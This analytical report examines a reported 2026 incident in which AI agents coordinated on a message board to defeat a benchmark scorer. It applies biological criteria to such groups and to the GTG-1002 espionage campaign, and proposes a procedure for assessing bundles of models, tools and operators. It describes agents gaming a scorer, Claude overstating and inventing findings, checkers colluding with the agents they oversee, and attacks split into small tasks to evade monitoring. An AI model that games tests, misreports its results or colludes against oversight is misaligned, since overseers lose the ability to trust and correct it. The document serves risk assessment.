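The wiki group seems to have been less integrated than the July group. Its members mainly pooled answers, which any member could use without further division of labour. The wiki does show that the July group was not a one-off. Multicellular life evolved independently many times, and groups of agents may likewise form repeatedly because similar models meet similar obstacles.

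### One goal or many matching ones

One explanation of the July events is that the group had its own goal of defeating the scorer, and its members served that goal. The alternative is that hundreds of agents were each trying to pass their own task, and a single cheat would have worked for all of them. Passengers who push a stalled bus cooperate for a similar reason, although each is going somewhere different.

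Much of the evidence suggests that the agents joined the attack for their own ends rather than the group's. AI classifiers examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. They tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. (An agent could have several tags, and the investigators did not check them in detail.) The board also attracted mainly agents that needed a cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of the benchmark's 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

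A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the situation with a board that no one had told the agents to use, and half of the agents could not finish their tasks. A single configuration line listing the board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another. If the stuck agents needed those keys, the agents that could have helped them never checked whether anyone needed help.

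But self-interest does not explain why many agents shared discoveries that could not benefit their own tasks, or why some stopped reasoning about those tasks altogether. A general habit of collaborating might explain both. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying that they had been trained to collaborate when this was helpful. The agents then contacted others much more often. The paper calls this evidence crude, but the result suggests that agents can start acting as a group without acquiring a group goal.

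The agents did not all agree to join the attack. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes some that looked at the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. It also notes that accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, while METR emphasises their curiosity about the scorer.

The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the agents' circumstances:

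| Change | If the group has its own goal | If each agent wants its own pass |
|---|---|---|
| An agent learns that it has already passed | It keeps working on the shared projects | It stops |
| Only ten agents can pass | The group backs whichever ten are best placed | Agents withhold findings and compete |
| An agent with a good chance of passing could give it up to help the group | It often does | It rarely does |
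| Some agents have tasks they can solve alone | They help anyway | They ignore the board |

Agents that just like to help would fall in between. They might go on helping after they had passed, but they would be less likely to give up a good chance of their own. A model of the group as one agent would be a valid causal abstraction only if it predicted the results of changes like these. Agent 49903's decision is slight evidence against a group goal, but it is a single case. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so for now researchers would have to run the tests on other models.

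### The fall in activity on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell sharply. This could mean that the group depended on its leaders, as an animal depends on its brain, but other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall alone doesn't show it.

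The evidence cannot show that messages fell because the coordinators stopped, since many ordinary members stopped at the same time. Fewer agents would have sent fewer messages even if the coordinators had contributed no more than other members. The attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know which.

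On 13 July the surviving agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and an agent that had not been among the eleven became an important coordinator. This resembles younger honeybees taking over from lost foragers, although we don't know how well the new coordinator replaced the old ones. To measure the effect of leadership, an experimenter would stop only the coordinators in some groups and an equal number of ordinary members in others, then compare how much the remaining agents achieved.

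### Grinbaum's "Board"

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents created a social order with authority over its own members. He calls it the Board, with a capital letter, to distinguish it from the message board that the agents used. It has four features:

- Nobody deliberately created it.
- Its rules and projects outlasted individual agents.
- It was one entity with different roles inside it.
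- Agents treated its demands as reasons to act.

Grinbaum's central idea is self-transcendence, in which individuals jointly produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. An agent that arrived on 11 July found owners, assignments and HOLDs already in place. KAM1196A wrote "We should obey collective", and others asked the board for permission or reported their worries to it. Grinbaum argues that to explain what such an agent did, we have to know the group's commitments and conventions as well as the agent's original task.

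He places the Board at "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation", and compares its independence to that of a queue or a market. He does not claim that it was an agent in List and Pettit's sense. It had porous boundaries and no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible.

A market meets Grinbaum's four conditions, since it is unplanned, outlives its traders, contains different roles and gives people reasons to act. Yet we don't usually need to ascribe a goal to it. The Board could also meet all four conditions while its members pursued separate goals.

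The evidence for its authority also has another possible explanation. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher suggested to them that training in collaboration could explain the behaviour. An agent trained to follow instructions from other agents might obey a HOLD without regarding it as the will of a collective. Compliance was also uneven, which weakens the case for authority, though people also break rules whose authority they accept. An experimenter could help settle this by showing agents the same request, once from an unknown agent and once as an established rule of the board. If they obeyed the rule more often, that would support Grinbaum.

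Grinbaum is more persuasive about how people tell the story. Within days, news reports were describing the agents as a "swarm" or a "hive mind" that wanted and decided things. He compares this with an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The records of the July agents contain no comparable moment when they became a group. An account that opens with the founder's request for help makes that request look like one, even though another board already existed and the rules came later. He also warns that blaming the Board could draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

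### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), so nobody could read them all. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that their own agents had lied.

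Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This matters particularly for judging whether the group was one agent, because an analyst that takes an agent's talk of teams, owners and phases at face value will make a loosely connected group look like an organisation. Grinbaum acknowledges that the reasoning agents write down may also differ from what drives their behaviour.

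The investigators had good coverage of the main board. They could identify the likely author of 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They saw less of what agents said elsewhere. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information. The investigators say, however, that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

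### Verdicts

These verdicts apply to the group on the main board from 8 to 13 July 2026:

| Criterion | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among groups | Several boards existed, and one attracted far more agents | No sign that successful boards gave rise to others; effect of training unknown | Not shown |
| Reproduction of the whole | Work passed to successors; the model had been trained while an earlier board was active | No new group is known to have inherited this one's traits | Not shown |
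| Suppression of conflict | HOLD, VETO and ownership often worked; no free-riding noticed | No penalties; some agents ignored the rules; little to compete for | Partly met |
| Specialisation and mutual dependence | Coordinators, recruiters and lanes; some experiments needed several agents | Agents switched roles easily; nobody tested the effect of removing one | Division of labour met, dependence partly met |
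| Unified behaviour | Hundreds of agents changed projects together; some took risks for the rest | Matching individual goals explain much of this; no controlled test of the original group | Undecided |

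## Bundles of models, tools and human operators in catastrophic-risk assessment

The agents on OpenAI's message board formed a group without anyone planning it. More often, someone assembles models and tools for a purpose and works with them. An assessor then has to decide how much of this bundle to test. Testing a model alone may miss what the bundle can do. Testing everything together takes more work, and a bad result may not show which part to fix.

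OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### The unit of assessment in current frameworks

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how these companies can show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems (products built around a model), but an assessment should still consider the system's architecture, other software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as the company can foresee them.

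Several provisions of the Code extend the assessment beyond a bare model:

- "Model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including versions with few or no safeguards.
- Tests have to match the tools and scaffolding of the expected use. (Scaffolding is the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.) They also have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model.
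- A company has to update its report if the model's integration into AI systems changes materially.
- A company may write one report for several models if nobody could understand the assessment of one without the others.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes some properties that resemble the biologists' criteria, such as a capability to self-replicate and tendencies to collude or conflict with other AI systems. The Code attributes these properties to individual models, however, so a company could record that its model tends to collude without testing what the model and its partners can do together. Rana and Singh's checklist for evolvable AI comes closer to judging a whole system by evolutionary criteria, but it covers selection and reproduction, not conflict or the division of labour.

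OpenAI's thresholds describe several different units, although most of them begin with the words "the model":

| Threshold | What has to be possible | Unit it describes |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | A person with basic technical training gets meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Model and novice |
| Critical, biological and chemical (one of two routes) | A model connected to equipment completes the whole process without human intervention | Model and equipment |
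| Critical, cybersecurity (one of two routes) | A model with tools finds and develops ways into many well-protected systems without human intervention | Model and tools |
| High, AI self-improvement | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Model and research staff |

These thresholds may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework that applies parts of its approach to legal requirements in California and the EU, and had described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

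Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities "a model must possess" to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. A later version of a released model needs a new assessment if it is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for accepting the risk. This rule would not cover an unchanged model that customers connected to powerful new tools, although the company also monitors its models after release. Under the EU Code, a material change in how customers use a model is itself a reason to update the report.

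METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. One common element is a set of thresholds at which "specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk". This description leaves open whether the capabilities must belong to one model or could belong to a bundle.

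Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, treat groups of agents more directly. Their companion report on managing the risks of AI agents includes "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of its ten principles, separate from others such as human oversight.

The EU, OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts still start from a model that one company provides. They cover tools and people mainly as conditions under which the company tests that model. This approach works reasonably well when the company can foresee how people will use the model, but less well for bundles that outsiders assemble in secret.

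### Parts, principals and the environment

A person who interacts with a bundle may be one of its parts, its principal (the person who sets the goal it pursues on their behalf) or part of its environment. Suppose a company uses AI agents to test a client's computer network for weaknesses. The client's manager, who ordered the test, is the principal. An analyst who checks the agents' findings is a part. An employee who notices a strange login and locks the account is part of the environment.

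An assessor can distinguish these roles by changing something about the person:

| Role | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person wants something else | The bundle pursues the new goal |
| Part | The person stops working | The bundle does worse unless another part takes over |
| Environment | The person responds differently to the bundle | The bundle changes its methods but keeps its goal |

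One person can be both the principal and a part of the bundle. The novice in OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold, for example, sets the goal and also does some of the work. People and software can reasonably be listed together as parts. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) defines an agent as a process that uses observations, internal states and resources to choose actions in pursuit of goals, and it includes humans.

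A human operator's job title doesn't reliably show what they do in a bundle. Suppose an operator has to approve every plan that a team of AI agents proposes, and an assessor secretly adds 10 dangerous plans to 90 harmless ones. If the operator approves all 100, removing the approval step would not change what the team does. If the operator rejects 8 of the dangerous plans, the step is a safeguard, and a test without the operator would overstate the danger from this bundle, though not from the model itself, which someone else could use without an operator who checks plans.

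The operator who instructs a bundle may be passing on someone else's wishes. In that case, replacing the operator would not change the bundle's goal, and an assessor would have to look beyond the operator to find the principal.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real bundle that people assembled to do harm. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

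The operators had built software in which one running copy of Claude divided an attack into small tasks for others. The copies used mostly standard, freely available security tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people accounted for 10% to 20% of the total effort:

| Stage | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost no role | Made the choice |
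| Surveying the targets' systems | Worked largely alone | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Prepared and carried out the work | Reviewed the findings and gave approval |
| Going further with stolen login details | Worked out what each login opened | Authorised use of the logins and access to sensitive systems |
| Handling stolen data | Searched and sorted it | Decided what to take and keep |
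| Keeping records | Did all of it | No role |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore contributed at most one seventh of the working time in each example, although that time included the decision to go ahead.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that cybersecurity critics doubted the 80% to 90% figure. One reason for caution is that Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, so its records would omit any planning the operators did elsewhere. The operators also had to build their software. Share of the work is also a poor measure of control, because a person who spends two minutes choosing a target still decides who is attacked.

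Claude also made mistakes that limited the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results carefully, so they did more than give permission.

### Scoring the bundle

The evidence supports some of the criteria much better than others:

| Criterion | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or missing | Verdict |
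|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among groups | The software ran against several targets at once | No sign that the operators compared versions and copied the best | Not shown |
| Reproduction of the whole | Detailed records let new operators take over; other teams apparently received access to hacked systems | A change of operators continues the same bundle; no copy of the whole is known | Not shown |
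| Suppression of conflict | The copies of Claude did the tasks they received | The operators obtained this by deception | Conflict hidden rather than suppressed |
| Specialisation and mutual dependence | People chose and approved, one copy coordinated, others carried out tasks with tools | The copies were general-purpose; nobody tested the effect of removing a part | Division of labour met, dependence partly met |
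| Unified behaviour | The campaign kept its aim over several days and many sessions | The aim came from people; no controlled test | Probably met within a campaign |

The bundle scores higher on unified behaviour than the July 2026 group because its operators gave it one aim and could redirect it. This unity came from the operators, and the software was designed to stop at the next point that required approval if they left.

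Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, but the operators wanted it to do harm, so they told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Their software also gave each copy a task that looked legitimate by itself. On Queller and Strassmann's two axes, the bundle had high cooperation and little visible conflict, but this depended on what Claude had been told. The infected ant is a closer comparison than a honeybee colony, because the ant's own body carries out actions that benefit the fluke.

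An assessor could test this by telling the model the full purpose of such a campaign and checking whether it continues. A refusal would show that the bundle depends on deceiving the model, but not that the bundle is harmless, because the operators would keep the purpose secret.

### What the choice of unit changes

A bundle can have a capability that none of its models has. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and all of them must succeed. One model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two steps and 5% of the time at each of the last two, while a second model has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes the task in 0.2% of attempts (0.9² × 0.05²). If each model does the steps it is good at, together they complete the task in 66% of attempts (0.9⁴).

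An operator can raise the success rate further without any technical skill beyond recognising a failure. If the operator checks each step and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 96%. A single model with the same help would still succeed less than 1% of the time. The GTG-1002 operators' checks probably mattered for a similar reason, since Claude's claims of success were unreliable. Jørgensen and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues, say that agents might combine individually harmless capabilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

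The goal of a bundle can also differ from the goals of its AI parts. An assessor who examined one copy of Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign would have found an agent trying to complete a security test, while the people who assigned the tests were aiming at espionage. An assessor has to infer an actor-critic system's goal from its behaviour, but in a case like GTG-1002, investigators can look for the people who set the goal.

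Removing one model stops a bundle only if the bundle cannot work without that model. Suppose a bundle uses one model from each of three companies, and each company independently has a 90% chance of detecting the misuse and cutting off access. If the bundle needs all three models, the chance of stopping it is 99.9%. If any one model is enough, all three companies have to cut off access, and the chance falls to 73%.

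Assessing loss of control one model at a time can miss the risk from a bundle whose models are interchangeable. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company might be able to shut down its own model at any moment while the bundle carried on with another. Anthropic could ban the accounts it found, but its report does not establish whether the operators continued elsewhere.

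### Checkers that fail together

Developers often use one AI model to check another, sometimes with a second checker in case the first one misses something. If each checker misses 10% of harmful outputs and their failures are independent, both miss only 1% of those outputs. If they always fail together, both miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the checkers' failures, the proportion of harmful outputs that both miss is

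0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of one half, both miss the same 5.5% of harmful outputs. An assessor can measure this overlap by giving both checkers the same 1,000 outputs that people have already judged harmful. If each checker misses 100, and 40 of these are the same, both miss 4%. That is four times the 1% an assessor would calculate from their separate scores by assuming that their misses are independent.

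Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a different model or a person may make a better second checker, even with a somewhat higher error rate. If the first model misses 10% of bad outputs, adding a checker that independently misses 20% reduces the share missed by both to 2%, while adding a copy that misses the same outputs as the first model leaves it at 10%.

A more serious possibility is that the checker cooperates with the agent it is meant to check, so that the two behave as one collective. OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" as an example of how a model might undermine its safeguards. Testing the checker on ordinary harmful outputs would not reveal this cooperation. An assessor could instead compare how much the checker misses when the two can communicate, as they do in the deployed system, with how much it misses when they cannot.

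Checks can also fail because each covers too little of the bundle's activity. Suppose an operator divides an attack into 50 tasks, and a checker has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the same as for an honest task. The chance of at least one flag is then about 40% for both the attack and an honest project with 50 tasks. More checks of the same kind would flag both more often without distinguishing them. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the GTG-1002 attack eventually triggered detection. The sustained activity was visible across many requests, though each task looked legitimate on its own.

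### Bounded agents

Most developers have made individual models larger and more general. Hyland and colleagues argue that this makes the models harder to understand and gives them more ways to cause harm, and that developers should instead build AI from groups of deliberately limited agents. Such a group could combine specialists with restricted knowledge, tools or permissions, so that the group can do a wide range of work although no single member can.

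They define a bounded agent as one that cannot perfectly achieve every goal in some set, or cannot do so without giving something up, because its information, design, resources or possible actions are limited. Whether a system is bounded therefore depends on which goals are in the set, since a calculator does arithmetic almost perfectly but is useless for proving theorems.

Different agents are limited by different resources. A chess program that stores the best move it has found for each position improves with more memory, while one that calculates moves during the game improves with more computing time. So an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a bundle could become should vary the resource that limits it. Giving the bundle more time will reveal little if it lacks permission to use a tool it needs.

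Hyland and colleagues give several reasons to expect groups of limited agents to have broad abilities. Specialists can do different parts of a task, and smaller models can solve some long problems more reliably after someone breaks them into simple steps. If a general problem-solver finds a solution once, the group can also store it as a skill that narrow agents can repeat. The group could then still do that task without the original problem-solver.

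Hyland and colleagues recommend dividing what is needed to cause harm among several agents. One agent might have dangerous knowledge but no authority to act, and another might propose actions that a third has to approve. The researchers warn against giving one agent combined access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, since an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that make the agent send out the data. They also recommend that messages between agents pass through channels that people can read and monitor.

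They concede that their approach gives less general capability for the same computing power. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide, and useful knowledge is often dangerous. Groups can develop behaviour that is harder to predict than a single model's. If the group needs a powerful coordinator with access to everything, this brings back the concentration of power the design was meant to avoid. They suggest narrow mandates and independent cross-checks for coordinators.

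The GTG-1002 bundle also consisted of agents with narrow tasks, and this division made the attack easier to hide. The case does not refute the proposal, because the operators limited what each copy of Claude knew about the attack's purpose but left its abilities intact, and they kept control of the overall plan. But it shows that dividing work is safe only if someone trustworthy can see how the tasks fit together.

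Assessing bounded agents one by one would be a mistake for the same reason. Hyland and colleagues suggest that regulators could assess components individually, and that specialised designs might face a lighter burden under the EU AI Act, whose heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models. A developer could then replace one regulated general model with twenty specialists that are together just as dangerous. Hyland and colleagues also say developers have to design for safety at the level of the whole system. Any lighter treatment of the parts should depend on developers doing so.

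The biological examples that Hyland and colleagues use, which include multicellular organisms, are also an imperfect model for a safe bundle. An animal's cells are limited and depend on each other, but they also serve one goal very effectively. A safe bundle needs limited parts that are less unified, because a checker is useful only if it does not share an interest in hiding mistakes. Some of the conflict that evolution suppresses in an organism is therefore worth keeping in a bundle.

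The proposal is an argument for a research programme, supported mainly by analogy and earlier work. It includes no test comparing a complete bounded system with a single model. The team measurements discussed earlier suggest that the result of such a comparison will vary with the task.

### An assessment procedure

The following procedure combines requirements from the frameworks, the causal test and the biologists' criteria. The full procedure does not appear in any of those sources, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

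1. **List the parts.** Record each model, tool, shared memory, checker and operator, along with what each can access. Note who sets the goals and who can stop the work. Samwald and colleagues already ask companies for a description of how software components feed into one another in systems that use their models, as far as the companies know.

2. **Try several boundaries.** Start with one model, then add its tools, the other models and the people. Testing every combination is impractical, so concentrate on parts that share a memory, a budget or a principal.

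3. **Record a profile.** Judge each criterion separately. Adding the results into a single score would hide differences that matter. For instance, a team with close cooperation but no descendants and a loose group that a developer keeps copying might get the same total, although they call for different precautions.

4. **Remove parts and intervene.** Remove interchangeable parts together, and give their computing budget to the rest. Change the principal's goal, block the usual method, and switch off any rule that keeps the parts from competing. Do this in an isolated environment, since a dangerous bundle may respond in ways nobody expected.

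5. **Assess the smallest unit that explains the hazard.** Find the fewest parts that come close to the danger of the whole bundle.

6. **Repeat the assessment when the bundle changes.** A new tool, a larger budget or a different operator can matter as much as a new model. A lineage of copied configurations also needs checks at intervals.

Step 5 needs an example. Suppose an assessor tests how often different parts of a bundle complete a simulated harmful task:

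| Unit tested | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Planning model alone | 2% |
| Planning and coding models without tools | 3% |
| Coding model with tools | 15% |
| Both models with tools | 60% |
| Both models with tools and shared memory | 62% |
| Whole bundle, including the operator | 64% |

The two models with their tools are the smallest unit that explains the hazard. The shared memory and the operator add little, so restricting them would not make this task much less likely to succeed. If the coding model with tools had completed 60% alone, the assessor could have returned to assessing one model, and that model's developer would have had a clear target for safeguards.

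The smallest unit can differ from one hazard to another. The same bundle might be able to steal data only with the operator's approval, in which case the operator belongs in the unit. Safeguards outside the smallest unit also need testing, because they affect whether the hazard leads to harm.

Outside assessors often can't do all this. A model's developer can't remove an unknown attacker's operators from the test, and the attacker's software may be secret. The developer can instead build a similar bundle and have its own staff act as the operators. This follows the EU Code's requirement to match the abilities of likely misusers, but the result depends on how well the staff imitate those misusers.

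### Three objections

**Groups can cause a catastrophe without being agents.** Jørgensen and colleagues mention research by Piatti and colleagues (2024) on how competition can lead AI agents to exhaust a shared resource quickly, even though each acts rationally by itself. The agents don't need a common goal for this to happen. An assessor who looked only for a single agent could conclude that such a group was safe.

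This is right, and it is why assessors should start from the hazard rather than the question of agency. Whether the group is an agent still affects the remedy. Competing agents might stop depleting the resource if each had a fixed quota, since none of them aims to exhaust it, but a collective with that aim would look for ways around the quota. The intervention tests in step 4 help tell these cases apart.

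**Calling a bundle one agent may dilute human responsibility.** Grinbaum raised this concern about the July group. It applies even more to GTG-1002, where people chose the victims, lied to the model and approved the intrusions. A headline that credits the AI with 80% to 90% of the work could lead readers to think the people were only 10% to 20% responsible.

A person's share of the work should not determine their share of the blame, just as someone who orders a burglary is still guilty when others carry it out. Assessors can therefore treat operators as parts of a bundle when predicting what it will do, and still record them as principals for whoever decides who is responsible. Samwald and colleagues require companies to assign responsibility for risks to particular levels of management, and want the person who monitors the risks to be separate from those who run research or products. These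 duties would be just as strong if the company assessed bundles instead of models.

The objection is harder to answer when several companies supply parts of a bundle and none of them sees the whole. Each could truthfully report that its part was harmless alone. Even if the bundle were named as the unit, regulators would still have to give someone the duty to assess it, perhaps whoever combines the parts. That would help with legitimate businesses but not with a group like GTG-1002, whose members would ignore the duty.

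The criteria have no agreed thresholds. Biologists disagree about how much internal conflict an organism can have, and nobody has established how much dependence makes a bundle one agent. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts from the same evidence. A company could also choose the boundary that gives the most convenient result.

Existing frameworks also rely on judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" has no obvious numerical meaning. But a capability threshold at least lets a company design a test around a stated task. The EU Code requires companies' risk tiers to be measurable, and it would be difficult to define a tier of "partly an organism" that two companies would apply in the same way.

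The criteria are therefore not ready to be used to decide whether a company may release a system, but they can help an assessor choose which combinations to test and what to change during the tests. A regulator that wanted a firm rule could base it on a measured capability of the bundle, for example by requiring a full assessment whenever a bundle completes a specified harmful task much more often than its best member does alone. The regulator would have to set the required difference in advance, so that companies could not choose it after seeing their results.
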